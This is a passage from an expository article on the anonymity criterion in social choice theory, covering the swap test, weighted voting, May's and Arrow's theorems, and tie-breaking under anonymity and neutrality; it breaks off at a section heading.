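# The anonymity criterion in social choice, and when rankings that weight users by activity violate it

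## What anonymity requires and how to check a rule for it

Social choice theory studies how groups turn their members' votes, preferences or judgments into a collective decision. Anonymity is one of its basic conditions for a voting procedure. It requires that the result stay the same when voters trade ballots, so the result cannot depend on who cast which ballot. Fishburn (1973), in *The Theory of Social Choice*, treats the condition as the formal version of "one man, one vote". May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved a theorem on majority rule between two options that has anonymity as one of its premises. Elections are the usual example, but the condition applies to any procedure that combines many people's input into one result, such as a website ordering its posts by clicks.

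### A small election

A committee of five has to pick a city for next year's meeting, and the candidates are Athens, Bergen and Cork. The five members are the voters. The three cities are the alternatives, meaning the options among which the group chooses. Each member hands in a ballot, which in this case is a ranking of all three cities. (A ballot could just as well hold a single name, a set of acceptable cities or a grade for each one.) The list of all the ballots, one per voter, is the profile:

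| Member | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chair) | Athens | Bergen | Cork |
| 2 | Athens | Cork | Bergen |
| 3 | Bergen | Cork | Athens |
| 4 | Bergen | Cork | Athens |
| 5 | Cork | Bergen | Athens |

A rule is a function that assigns a collective outcome to every possible profile. The outcome may be a winner, a tie or a ranking of the alternatives. Under plurality rule, the alternative with the most first places wins. In this profile, Athens and Bergen tie with two first places each, and Cork has one. The Borda count gives an alternative two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, so Bergen wins with 6 points, ahead of Cork with 5 and Athens with 4.

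Both rules also have to produce an outcome for profiles that never came up. There are six ways to rank three cities, so five members can produce 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776 profiles, and a rule covers all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* treats a rule as just this mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of the written instructions behind it. Two procedures with very different instructions are therefore the same rule if they agree on every profile. This definition decides some cases later on.

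### The definition

Number the voters from 1 to n, and write R_1 for the ballot of voter 1, R_2 for the ballot of voter 2, and so on. A rule f is anonymous if

f(R_1, ..., R_n) = f(R_σ(1), ..., R_σ(n))

for every profile and every permutation σ. A permutation is a reshuffling of the numbers 1 to n. Suppose σ exchanges 1 and 3 and leaves the other numbers alone. Then the right-hand side, for the committee, is f(R_3, R_2, R_1, R_4, R_5). Member 1 now holds the ballot that member 3 wrote, member 3 holds the one that member 1 wrote, and the equation says that the committee must end up with the same city as before.

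The anonymity criterion does not depend on ballots being rankings. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) defines it with the same equation for approval ballots, on which a voter marks any number of acceptable alternatives. For votes that name a single candidate, *Majority rule as a unique voting method in elections with multiple candidates* (Krukowski, 2023) explains that a vote counts the same whether Mr Smith or Mr Jones cast it.

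Some rules use chance, for instance to break ties, so the same profile can lead to different winners. *A voting theory primer for rationalists* defines anonymity for these rules as the requirement that permuting the ballots leave the probability of each outcome unchanged. A rule that draws one ballot at random and elects its top choice meets this requirement. Although one ballot decides the result, every voter's ballot is equally likely to be drawn.

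An equivalent and often more useful definition of anonymity is that the outcome depends only on the tally, meaning how many voters cast each kind of ballot. If two profiles have the same tally, they contain the same ballots the same number of times, so some permutation turns one into the other, and an anonymous rule must give both the same outcome. Conversely, reshuffling ballots among voters never changes the tally, so it can't change the outcome of a rule that uses only the tally.

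*A tour of social choice theory* (Manning, 2025) gives the example of an election with two candidates and the ballots A, A, B, A, B. Five voters with two options can produce 32 profiles. Ten of those contain three As and two Bs, and an anonymous rule must give the same result for all ten. The 32 profiles therefore reduce to six cases, one for each number of As from zero to five.

With more voters the saving is enormous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reproduces an example from the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French theorist of voting, in which 81 voters rank three candidates:

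| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 29 | B, A, C |
| 10 | B, C, A |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 1 | C, B, A |

A Borda count on this list needs only six numbers and none of the 81 names. A has 31 first places and 39 second places, which makes 2 × 31 + 39 = 101 points. The same calculation gives B 109 points and C 33.

The tally version also shows how much anonymity rules out. Fishburn counts the possible rules for three voters and two alternatives when voters may abstain and the group may tie. There are 3 to the power 27, more than seven trillion. An anonymous rule's outcome can depend only on how many voters chose each side, and with three voters there are just ten such pairs of numbers. That leaves 3 to the power 10, or 59,049 rules, about one in 130 million of the original total.

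### Anonymity is not secrecy

In social choice theory, a rule is anonymous if exchanging voters' ballots never changes the result. This differs from the everyday sense of an anonymous vote, in which nobody can find out how you voted. A parliament can publish every member's vote by name and still use an anonymous rule, because the clerk counts the ayes and noes regardless of who cast them. A company can hide its shareholders' votes from everyone except the registrar and still use a rule that isn't anonymous. If the registrar multiplies each vote by the number of shares behind it, exchanging a large shareholder's choice with a small one's can change the result.

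Fishburn observes that weighted voting needs names on the ballots, because someone has to attach the right weight to each, whereas an anonymous rule can do without names. So if all the ballots look alike and nobody, including the counters, can match a ballot to a person, the rule must be anonymous. But a rule can also be anonymous when everyone knows who cast each vote, as the roll call shows.

### The swap test

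The definition turns into a check that anyone can run:

1. List the voters.
2. State what a ballot contains, and which ballots a voter may cast.
3. Take a profile and work out the outcome. Exchange the ballots of two voters, leave everyone else's alone, and work out the outcome again.
4. If the two outcomes differ, the rule violates anonymity and the test is over. If they agree, go on to another pair or another profile.

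Anonymity covers every permutation of the ballots, but testing exchanges of two ballots is enough, because any permutation can be built from such exchanges. Suppose five committee members hold the ballots in some scrambled order. Member 1 trades with whoever holds the ballot member 1 should have, and then members 2, 3 and 4 do the same in turn. After at most four trades, everyone holds the right ballot. If no single trade can ever change the outcome, a series of four can't change it either.

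You only need to test member 1 against each of the other four, not all ten pairs. Members 2 and 4, for example, can trade through member 1 if member 1 trades with 2, then with 4, then with 2 again.

Swapping ballots must leave the outcome unchanged at every profile, including those nobody has seen, because the second swap in a chain starts from the profile that the first one produced. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2022) has separate notation for anonymity at a single profile and anonymity of a rule. A rule satisfies anonymity at a profile if no reshuffling of those particular ballots changes the outcome, and it satisfies anonymity only if this holds at all profiles.

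Anonymity requires that every exchange of ballots leave the outcome unchanged, so one exchange that changes it proves a violation, but a few that don't change it can't prove the rule anonymous. A rule in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) shows how hard a violation can be to find. It matches Minimax, an anonymous rule that picks the alternative whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, except when the whole electorate consists of two designated voters, i and j, with exactly opposite rankings. Minimax would then declare a tie, but this rule picks i's favorite. Exchanging the two ballots changes the winner, so the rule violates anonymity. Tests on elections with three or more voters would never reveal this, and when i and j are the only voters, only 6 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings of three alternatives would.

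If a rule passes on many randomly drawn profiles, that is some evidence that violations are rare. Establishing that there are none requires checking every case or analyzing the rule itself. A computer can check every case for a small group, and for the committee, 7,776 profiles times four pairs is about 31,000 comparisons. For a larger group, one has to examine how the rule reaches its outcome and show that it uses only the tally.

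### Four rules under the test

Plurality satisfies anonymity because each alternative's score is a sum with one term per ballot, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If members 1 and 3 of the committee exchange ballots, Athens still has two first places, Bergen two and Cork one. The Borda count satisfies anonymity for the same reason, with points of 2, 1 and 0 in place of 1, 0 and 0.

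If member 5 is a dictator, the outcome is always whatever member 5 ranks first, which is Cork on the committee's profile. Exchanging the ballots of members 5 and 1 changes the outcome to Athens, so the rule violates anonymity. A test that tries only some of the exchanges could easily miss this, because six of the ten pairs of members don't include member 5, and exchanging ballots within those pairs never changes the outcome.

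Plurality voting with a chair who breaks ties violates anonymity, though many real committees work this way and few people think of them as unequal. Suppose member 1 is the chair and settles any tie according to the chair's own ranking. If Athens and Bergen are tied and the chair prefers Athens, Athens wins. If members 1 and 3 then exchange ballots, the first places are still split two, two and one, so the tie remains, but the chair's ballot now has Bergen on top, and Bergen wins. The violation occurs only at tied profiles, so a committee could go for years without the chair's privilege affecting a result.

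The way a group breaks ties can therefore violate anonymity even if the underlying rule satisfies it. *Regret-free truth-telling voting rules* (2022) considers rules that treat voters and alternatives symmetrically, and two ways to choose a single winner when such a rule ends in a tie. One uses a fixed order of the alternatives, such as alphabetical order. This preserves anonymity because no voter has a special role, but it violates neutrality, the matching condition for alternatives, since Athens would beat Bergen in every tie because of its name. The other uses one particular voter's ranking, as in the case of the chair, which violates anonymity. A coin toss would avoid both problems, if the group accepts a random outcome.

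Fishburn shows that a tie-breaking privilege amounts to extra weight in a group of three that votes on two alternatives. Voter 1 breaks any tie, or voter 2 does if voter 1 abstains. This rule gives the same results as assigning the three voters weights of 4, 3 and 2 and letting the side with more total weight win.

### When unequal weights break the condition and when they don't

Unequal weights do not always violate anonymity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists weighted majority rules with unequal weights among the rules that do. This is a sound general warning, but a small example shows why it is too strong if taken literally.

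A rule can use unequal weights and still be anonymous. For example, three voters with weights 3, 2 and 2 choose between two alternatives, nobody abstains, and an alternative needs a total weight of 4 to win. No voter can reach 4 alone, but any two can, since voter 1 and either of the others total 5 and the two lighter voters total 4. The outcome in every profile is therefore the same as under majority rule with one vote each. Since a rule is the mapping from profiles to outcomes, this rule is anonymous. Swapping any two voters' ballots leaves the outcome unchanged in all eight profiles.

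If the weights are instead 5, 1 and 1, with 4 still needed to win, voter 1 is a dictator. Voter 1 can win alone, and the other two together have a weight of only 2. If voter 1 chooses x and the others choose y, x wins. If voters 1 and 2 then exchange ballots, y wins with a weight of 6.

A smaller gap in weights can also violate anonymity. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, a set of slides on May's theorem, uses a majority rule that counts individual 1's vote twice to show that anonymity does not follow from May's other conditions. With three voters, the weights are 2, 1 and 1. Voter 1 alone against the other two ties 2 to 2, but voter 2 alone against the other two loses 3 to 1. The result depends on who the lone dissenter is, so the rule violates anonymity.

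So the size of the weights is a poor guide to whether a rule is anonymous. Fishburn points out that only the comparisons between sums of weights determine the rule. For three voters, the weights (4, 3, 2), (11, 9, 3) and (100, 97, 96) all define the same rule. In a vote between two alternatives, a rule treats two voters differently if some group of other voters wins when one of the two joins it but not when the other joins instead. With weights 3, 2 and 2, there is no such group for any pair. With weights 5, 1 and 1, the empty group meets the condition, because voter 1 wins alone and neither of the others does.

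The 3-2-2 result is fragile, and it would be a mistake to lean on it. Each of the following changes breaks it:

- Add a fourth voter with weight 2. The total is now 9 and a majority of the weight is 5. The heavy voter and one light voter have 5 and win, while two light voters have 4 and don't.
- Let voters abstain, and let the side with more weight win, instead of asking for 4. If voter 1 chooses x, voter 2 chooses y and voter 3 stays home, x wins by 3 to 2. Exchange the first two ballots and y wins.
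- Add a third alternative and let the one with the most weight win. If the three voters choose three different alternatives, the choice of the heavy voter wins every time.

The last of these is a case of plurality with unequal positive weights, which *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (2026) uses as the standard example of a rule that lacks anonymity but keeps other good properties. With a threshold of 4, however, abstentions do not affect the rule, because it still takes two supporters, whoever they are, to reach the threshold.

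Fishburn also gives a measure of how unequal the voters become when abstention is allowed. With three voters, each of whom can vote for either side or abstain, the other two can act in nine combinations, and the measure counts those in which the remaining voter's ballot can affect the outcome. With weights 3, 2 and 2 and the heavier side winning, the counts are 7, 5 and 5, which gives voter 1 41% of the total effectiveness and the others 29% each. With weights 5, 1 and 1, the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, and the light voters have influence only because the heavy one sometimes abstains. The measure treats all combinations as equally likely, which Fishburn concedes is a possible weakness, and real voters are surely more predictable. Still, it confirms that a weight of 3 against 2 and 2, which gave no advantage when everyone had to vote, gives a substantial one when people may abstain.

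### What the condition leaves open

Anonymity requires a rule to treat voters equally, and a bad rule can do that. Krukowski uses a rule that declares a tie regardless of the ballots. It is anonymous because voters can't change the outcome by exchanging ballots, and it is also neutral. Another of Krukowski's rules puts the candidates in a fixed order and elects the first one who has any votes, so a candidate with one vote can beat a candidate with a thousand. This rule is anonymous too, because the only information it uses from the ballots is the tally. The perverse rule that elects the alternative most voters reject is also anonymous. Ensuring that the outcome follows the votes in any sensible way requires a separate condition.

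Anonymity can also seem too demanding. Elections by district violate it, because swapping two voters' ballots across a district line can flip a seat. Yet Yariv and co-authors point out in *Equitable Voting Rules* that many procedures of this sort give all voters identical roles.

A more basic gap in the test is that its equation takes voters 1 to n as given, without specifying who belongs on the list. Suppose only landowners vote in a town, by simple majority. The rule is anonymous if the list includes only landowners. If the list includes every adult and the rule ignores the ballots of those without land, the same practice violates anonymity, because swapping a landowner's ballot with a tenant's can change the result.

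*On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences* (Endriss, 2026) defines anonymity for online policy debates, where the set of participants varies. Its definition requires the outcome to stay the same when voters exchange ballots with each other or with people outside the current electorate. Suppose a club decides by simple majority when its founder attends and requires unanimity when the founder is away. At any one meeting, the members present can trade ballots without changing the outcome. But replacing the founder with an absent member who casts the same ballot may change the outcome. The club's rule therefore passes the ordinary anonymity test at each meeting but fails Endriss's version. Endriss's version still doesn't determine whom the club should admit.

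*Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023) allows voters to have different voting rights and distinguishes two versions of anonymity. Plain anonymity covers only ballot exchanges between voters with the same rights. Strong anonymity covers exchanges between any two voters, which makes sense if the organizers assigned the rights at random among many voters, as the French online primary LaPrimaire.org did. If no two voters have the same rights, plain anonymity leaves no exchanges to test, so even a dictatorship passes.

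The verdict also depends on the second step, stating what a ballot contains. In the example with weights 5, 1 and 1, if the weight belongs to the voter, exchanging ballots moves the choices but not the weights, and the rule fails. If the ballot itself reads "five votes for x" and anyone may write any number on it, exchanging ballots moves the five votes along with the choice. The totals stay the same and the rule passes, even if the same person always writes the largest number. In a ranking that treats a user's clicks as the ballot, the weight is likewise part of the ballot.

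## Combining anonymity with other conditions on a voting rule

A voting rule can satisfy anonymity and still ignore the votes or elect the least popular alternative, so social choice theorists combine anonymity with other conditions. With two alternatives, only majority rule satisfies anonymity and a few other plausible conditions. If the rule must also always pick a single winner, then for many elections no rule meets all the conditions.

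### May's theorem

May's theorem of 1952 concerns a group that chooses between two alternatives, x and y. A voter's ballot is 1 for x, −1 for y or 0 for indifference. The outcome uses the same numbers, with 0 for a tie. May places four conditions on the rule f:

- Decisiveness: f gives exactly one outcome for every profile. A tie counts as an outcome.
- Anonymity: redistributing the ballots among the voters leaves the outcome unchanged.
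- Neutrality: f(−D_1, ..., −D_n) = −f(D_1, ..., D_n), where D_i is voter i's ballot. If every voter reverses sides, the outcome reverses too, so neither alternative has a built-in advantage.
- Positive responsiveness: if the outcome is x or a tie, and one voter moves toward x while the others stay put, the outcome becomes (or remains) x.

Hansen's slides on the theorem list the second condition as "egalitarian". *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2020) quotes May's remark that the condition "might well be termed anonymity", although "a more usual label is equality".

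By the theorem, a rule meets all four conditions if and only if it is simple majority rule, under which the side with more votes wins and equal numbers produce a tie. Checking that majority rule meets them is easy. Proving that no other rule does takes four steps. Let p be the number of voters who choose x and q the number who choose y.

1. By anonymity, the outcome depends only on the tally, which here comes down to p and q, since everyone else is indifferent.
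2. Suppose p = q, and reverse every ballot. The two counts trade places, but they are equal, so the tally hasn't changed and neither has the outcome. Neutrality requires the outcome to reverse. A tie is the only outcome that is its own reverse, so the outcome is a tie.
3. Suppose p is larger, say with four voters for x, two for y and one indifferent. Change two of the ballots for x to indifference. The count is now 2 to 2, a tie by step 2. Change the two ballots back, one at a time. By positive responsiveness, the first change turns the tie into a win for x, and the second leaves x the winner. The same argument works for any lead.
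4. If q is larger, reverse all the ballots, apply step 3 and reverse the result.

With three voters, neutrality and positive responsiveness eliminate all but one of the 59,049 anonymous rules. Each anonymous rule assigns an outcome to ten pairs (p, q). Neutrality forces a tie at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and groups the other eight pairs into four mirror-image couples, in which one outcome determines the other. That leaves 3^4 = 81 rules, and positive responsiveness eliminates 80 of them.

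Step 3 works only if voters can declare indifference. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* gives a proof that doesn't require this. Suppose three voters choose x, two choose y, and y wins or ties. If one supporter of x switches to y, then y must become the sole winner, three votes to two. But this new profile is the original one with x and y exchanged (and perhaps the voters reshuffled), so x must win or tie, which is a contradiction.

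*Formalizing May's Theorem* (2022) reports a version of the proof that the proof-checking program Coq has verified line by line.

### What each condition contributes

None of the four conditions follows from the other three. Hansen's slides give a rule that fails each one alone:

| Rule | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Majority rule, except that the group adopts both x and y when the votes are equal | Decisiveness |
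| Majority rule in which voter 1 counts twice | Anonymity |
| x wins with more than twice as many votes as y, ties with exactly twice as many, and loses otherwise | Neutrality |
| An alternative wins only if every voter chooses it, and otherwise there is a tie | Positive responsiveness |

The two-thirds requirement in the third row favors y, typically the status quo, because y wins whenever x falls short. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1998) describes a neutral version, in which the alternatives tie unless two thirds of the voters prefer one to the other. This version is also anonymous, but it fails positive responsiveness because one extra vote usually leaves the tie in place.

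*May's Theorem with an Infinite Population* (Fey 2002) splits positive responsiveness into two conditions. Monotonicity requires that extra support never hurt an alternative, and the "fragility of ties" requires that a single changed vote break a tie. Anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity alone characterize the whole family of quota rules, from simple majority to unanimity. The case for majority rule over a supermajority requirement with ties therefore depends entirely on the fragility of ties. Someone who thinks a group should stay undecided until the lead is substantial has no reason to accept that condition.

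Without monotonicity, a rule can meet the other conditions and still be absurd. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) mentions the rule that chooses x whenever x has an odd number of supporters. With three voters and no abstentions, exactly one of the two alternatives has an odd number, so this rule is anonymous and neutral and never produces a tie. But when the vote splits two to one, it elects the alternative with one vote.

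The theorem also requires a finite number of voters. Economists sometimes model an endless sequence of future generations as an infinite electorate, and Fey shows that no rule for such an electorate satisfies neutrality, positive responsiveness and anonymity under every permutation. This is because a permutation can turn any infinite set of supporters with infinitely many opponents into any other such set. For example, if every third voter supports x and the rest oppose it, some permutation exchanges the supporters with the opponents, so the group has to declare a tie. Fey therefore requires anonymity only under a restricted class of permutations.

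### Anonymity and Arrow's theorem

Arrow's impossibility theorem is about rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more alternatives into a collective ranking. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, restates its four conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every profile.
- The Pareto principle: if every voter prefers x to y, the collective ranking places x above y.
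- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how the voters order those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no voter's strict preferences always become the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four.

Anonymity is stronger than non-dictatorship. Every dictatorship fails the swap test, but so do many rules without a dictator, such as majority rule where one member has two votes.

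No rule without a dictator meets the other conditions of Arrow's theorem, so no anonymous rule does either. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that no rule satisfying anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto principle can produce a consistent ranking for every profile. However, their neutrality is stronger than the usual kind because it includes independence of irrelevant alternatives. With ordinary neutrality, these conditions are compatible. For example, the Borda count is anonymous and neutral, respects unanimous preferences and always yields a ranking, though it violates independence.

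Starting from anonymity also makes the impossibility easy to prove for three voters and three alternatives. Together with Dasgupta and Maskin's neutrality, anonymity implies that the comparison of any two alternatives depends only on how many voters prefer each, and in the same way for every pair. The remaining question is what the group should do when two voters prefer one alternative and the third prefers the other.

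- If the two prevail, the ballots abc, bca and cab put a above b, b above c and c above a, which is not a ranking.
- If the one prevails, the same ballots produce the reverse cycle.
- If the result is a tie, take the ballots abc, bac and acb. Then a ties with b, and b ties with c, so a has to tie with c. But all three voters prefer a to c.

Anyone who wants anonymity therefore gains nothing by relaxing non-dictatorship and has to relax one of the other conditions. Dasgupta and Maskin relax unrestricted domain. Majority comparisons form a consistent ranking when, for example, the alternatives lie on a line from left to right and voters like an alternative less the farther it is from their favorite (setting aside exact 50-50 splits). They prove that, for large electorates, majority rule gives consistent rankings on every restricted set of preferences where some rule with their anonymity, neutrality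 and Pareto conditions does. Any rule other than majority rule fails on some set of preferences where majority rule succeeds.

### Extensions to more than two alternatives

May thought that pairwise choices would settle choices from larger sets. Arrow objected, in a passage that Hansen reproduces, that a group may choose x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {z, x}, in which case the pairwise choices do not determine the choice from all three. Arrow added that both plurality voting and the Borda count satisfy May's conditions when there are more than two alternatives. Singling out one rule therefore requires either another condition or ballots that carry less information.

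Goodin and List (2004), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, restrict each ballot to naming one alternative or abstaining. They prove that plurality rule is then the only rule that works for all profiles and satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. The key step resembles May's. Anonymity means that only the vote totals matter. Suppose a has five votes, b has three, c has one, and b wins. If we exchange the names of a and b, then b has five votes and a has three, and a wins by neutrality. But b has gained two votes from a compared with the original totals, so b must be the sole winner by positive responsiveness, which is a contradiction. An alternative therefore can't win if another has more votes.

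Goodin and List's defense of plurality rule is conditional. Plurality rule has well-known faults, such as electing a candidate when most voters prefer a particular rival, but a ballot with one name on it doesn't contain the information needed to detect them. Goodin and List don't defend collecting so little information. When voters may approve several alternatives, their argument leads to approval voting instead. They also limit the claim to decisions in which there is no legitimate reason to treat voters unequally, and name some expert panels as exceptions.

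Maskin keeps full rankings and weakens Arrow's independence condition. Suppose 45% of voters rank x, z, y and 55% rank y, x, z. With 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places, the Borda count gives x 245 points per 100 voters, y 210 and z 145. If the first group moves z to the bottom, y gets 255 and x still has 245, so y overtakes x although nobody has changed their mind about x and y, which independence forbids. Maskin argues that z's position matters because a voter who places z between x and y probably cares more about the difference between them. His condition therefore lets the collective order of x and y depend on how many alternatives each voter places between them, as well as on which one the voter prefers.

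The Borda count is the only voting rule that satisfies the modified condition together with unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and two technical conditions, continuity and ranking consistency. Continuity rules out certain abrupt jumps in the outcome. Ranking consistency requires that if several separate populations arrive at the same strict ranking, its top alternative also comes first when they vote together.

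An earlier draft, Maskin (2020), *Arrow's IIA Condition, May's Axioms, and the Borda Count*, uses anonymity in a simple case where a third of the voters rank xyz, a third yzx and a third zxy. Anonymity and neutrality require the group to be indifferent among x, y and z, because rotating the names of the alternatives only changes which voters hold which ranking. Two thirds of the voters rank x directly above y, and one third rank y above x with z in between. Under the modified condition, only these proportions affect the order of x and y, so x and y tie at these proportions whenever voters hold only these three rankings. By positive responsiveness, x beats y once more than two thirds rank x directly above y. The Borda count has the same threshold, because a voter who places z in between gives y two more points than x, while each of the others gives x only one more than y.

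Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite electorates by replacing continuity with a condition that limits how much a small change in preferences can affect the outcome.

*An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* adds two main conditions to May's for voters who rank the alternatives. A new voter who ranks a winning alternative first must not make it lose, and a losing alternative must not make another lose if the other would win without it and would beat it head to head. Any rule that meets these conditions, along with some weaker technical ones, must choose from among the Minimax winners in every three-way election. Minimax elects the alternative whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest.

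Requiring anonymity doesn't help to choose among plurality, Borda and Minimax, which are all anonymous and neutral but can elect different candidates. In Maskin's example with 45% and 55%, Borda elects x, while plurality and Minimax elect y. In another of Maskin's examples, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio, 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Plurality elects Trump, while Borda and Minimax elect Kasich, whom 60% prefer to Trump.

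### The clash with always naming one winner

A resolute rule always names a single winner. May's conditions permit ties, and step 2 of the proof shows that they sometimes require them. Suppose two voters disagree, one choosing Athens and the other Bergen, and a resolute rule names Athens. If the cities' names are swapped on both ballots, Bergen must win by neutrality. But the swap has the same effect as exchanging the two voters' ballots, so Athens must still win by anonymity. The same contradiction arises if the rule names Bergen, and in any evenly divided electorate.

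With three alternatives, an odd number of voters doesn't always help. Suppose three voters submit these rankings, and rename a as b, b as c and c as a:

| Voter | Original ballot | After renaming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | abc | bca |
| 2 | bca | cab |
| 3 | cab | abc |

The right-hand column contains the same three ballots as the middle one, but voter 1 now has voter 2's, voter 2 has voter 3's, and voter 3 has voter 1's. If a won originally, neutrality requires b to win after the renaming, but anonymity requires a to win. The same contradiction arises if b or c won originally.

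Whether this can happen depends on the numbers of voters and alternatives. Moulin found the exact condition, which *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) states and proves again. When n voters submit full rankings of m alternatives, an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule exists if and only if m is not a sum of divisors of n greater than 1. The sum may consist of a single divisor, may repeat divisors and may include n itself. For small m, the condition works out as follows:

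| Alternatives | Numbers of voters for which no such rule exists |
|---|---|
| 2 | Even numbers |
| 3 | Multiples of 3 |
| 4 | Even numbers |
| 5 | Multiples of 5 or 6 |
| 6 | Even numbers and multiples of 3 |

An example with six voters and five alternatives shows why sums matter, since 5 = 2 + 3. The ballots are abcde, badec, abecd, bacde, abdec and baecd. Swapping the names a and b, while renaming c as d, d as e and e as c, turns each ballot into the next one in the list and the last into the first. The renaming leaves the set of ballots unchanged but moves every alternative, so an anonymous and neutral rule cannot choose a single winner.

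The converse follows from a counting argument. Call a renaming of the alternatives a symmetry of a profile if it leaves the tally unchanged. A resolute rule that is anonymous and neutral can only elect an alternative that every symmetry leaves in place. Suppose a profile has g symmetries, including the one that changes nothing. They turn each full ranking into g different rankings, which must all occur equally often, so g divides n. The symmetries can carry a given alternative to a set of alternatives whose size divides g, and hence n. If every alternative is moved by at least one symmetry, each of these sets has at least two members. The sizes of the distinct sets add up to m, so m is a sum of divisors of n greater than 1.

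Even when Moulin's condition is met, an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule may have to elect an alternative that everyone ranks last. With four voters and three alternatives, such a rule exists, because 3 is not a sum of 2s and 4s. But suppose two voters rank abc and two rank bac. Exchanging the names a and b leaves the tally unchanged, so neither can win, and the rule has to elect c. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (2015) studies rules that never elect an alternative when every voter prefers the same other alternative to it. For these rules, the arithmetical condition is much stricter, and in most cases no anonymous, neutral and resolute version exists.

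### Xia's generalization

*Most Equitable Voting Rules*, by Xia, extends Moulin's result to other ballots and outcomes. A ballot may be a ranked list of l alternatives or an unordered set of l. The outcome may be a ranked list of k alternatives or an unordered set of k. No anonymous, neutral and resolute rule exists if and only if one can split m into positive whole numbers, here called parts, that meet two requirements:

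- If the outcome is a ranked list of k, fewer than k of the parts equal 1. If it is a set of k, no selection of the parts adds up to k.
- The number of voters n is a sum of permitted numbers, with repeats allowed. Each way of drawing l alternatives from the parts gives one permitted number. For ranked ballots, it is the least common multiple of the parts drawn from. For unordered ballots, first replace each such part s, from which the ballot draws t alternatives, by lcm(s, t)/t, and then take the least common multiple.

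With full rankings and one winner, a ballot draws on every part, no part may equal 1, and the condition reduces to Moulin's.

With less informative ballots, the clash can be unavoidable. If voters approve two of four alternatives and the outcome must be a ranked list of two, no such rule exists for any number of voters, because everyone might approve the same two and leave no basis for ranking one above the other. For elections in which voters may rank up to some number of alternatives and one must win, Xia finds that the clash occurs for every sufficiently large electorate if there are five alternatives or at least seven. This result covers the 2021 Democratic primary for mayor of New York, which had 13 candidates, up to five ranks and close to a million voters. The clash arises because votes can be tied in a way that singles out no candidate. For example, if 100 voters each name one of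 13 candidates, seven candidates could receive 4 votes each and the other six 12 votes each, so that every candidate is tied with at least five others.

Such exact patterns are very unlikely in a large election with a single winner. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* notes, for instance, that the share of profiles with a Minimax tie approaches zero as the number of voters grows. But when ballots and outcome are both full rankings, the clash is unavoidable whenever n has a divisor between 2 and m, a condition due to Bubboloni and Gori that Xia's theorem also covers. This includes every case with at least two voters and at least as many items as voters, since n divides itself. On a website where many posts have one click or none, ties will be common.

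### Choosing how to break ties

A designer who needs a definite order has to bring in something besides the ballots, or else show some items as tied. Each option has its own cost:

| Method | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|
| Leave the tie | Resoluteness |
| Let a designated voter decide | Anonymity |
| Use a fixed order of the alternatives | Neutrality |
| Draw lots | An outcome that the ballots alone determine |

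If a lottery breaks ties, a recount of the same ballots may produce a different winner. A website that sorts tied posts by age or title is using a fixed order, and one that lets a moderator's own rating settle ties is using a designated voter.

Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves that the problem is general and arises in chess tournaments and sports leagues as well as elections. (Feys uses "anonymity" for equal treatment of the competitors, which corresponds to neutrality here.) If a symmetry of the available data maps one tied competitor to another, no method that treats competitors equally can use those data to separate them. Every reasonable strict tie-breaker therefore combines a part determined by the data with an arbitrary ordering of any competitors still tied.

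An arbitrary tie-breaker should therefore come last. In Section 1, the committee of five had a plurality tie between Athens and Bergen. Alphabetical order would pick Athens, but the second and third places on the ballots distinguish the two cities, and the Borda count favors Bergen. The number of symmetries of a profile with five voters and three cities must divide both 5 and 6, so every such profile has only the trivial symmetry. The committee could break every tie from the ballots alone and satisfy all three conditions.

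Xia proves that, in all the settings covered by the generalization, any anonymous and neutral rule has a tie-breaking method that preserves the three conditions at every profile where this is possible. The method groups profiles that differ only in the names of voters and alternatives and picks one representative of each group. It chooses a winner there that no symmetry moves, if the tied set contains one, and translates that choice back to the other profiles in the group. For full rankings, Xia gives an algorithm that does this in reasonable computing time. The winner may be hard to justify to a losing candidate, since the choice within the representative profile can be arbitrary. For most purposes, a second count that people can understand, such as Borda points after a plurality tie, followed by a lottery if that also ties, seems the better compromise.

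## Weaker standards of equal treatment, from equal roles to equal influence

Elections by district fail the swap test, though most people would not say that they favor particular voters. Suppose nine voters live in three districts, with voters 1 to 3 in the north, 4 to 6 in the center and 7 to 9 in the south. Each district backs its majority's choice, and the alternative that carries at least two districts wins. Voters 1 to 5 choose A and voters 6 to 9 choose B, so A carries the north and the center and wins. If voters 5 and 9 exchange ballots, the center and the south each favor B by two to one, and B wins even though A still has five of the nine votes.

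The rule therefore violates anonymity, but it is hard to name a voter it privileges. Voter 5's ballot counted for more than voter 9's only because the center was closely divided and the south was not, and at other profiles voter 9's counts for more. A dictator, by contrast, has the same power at every profile. Both this rule and dictatorship fail anonymity, but several weaker standards distinguish them.

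### Equal roles

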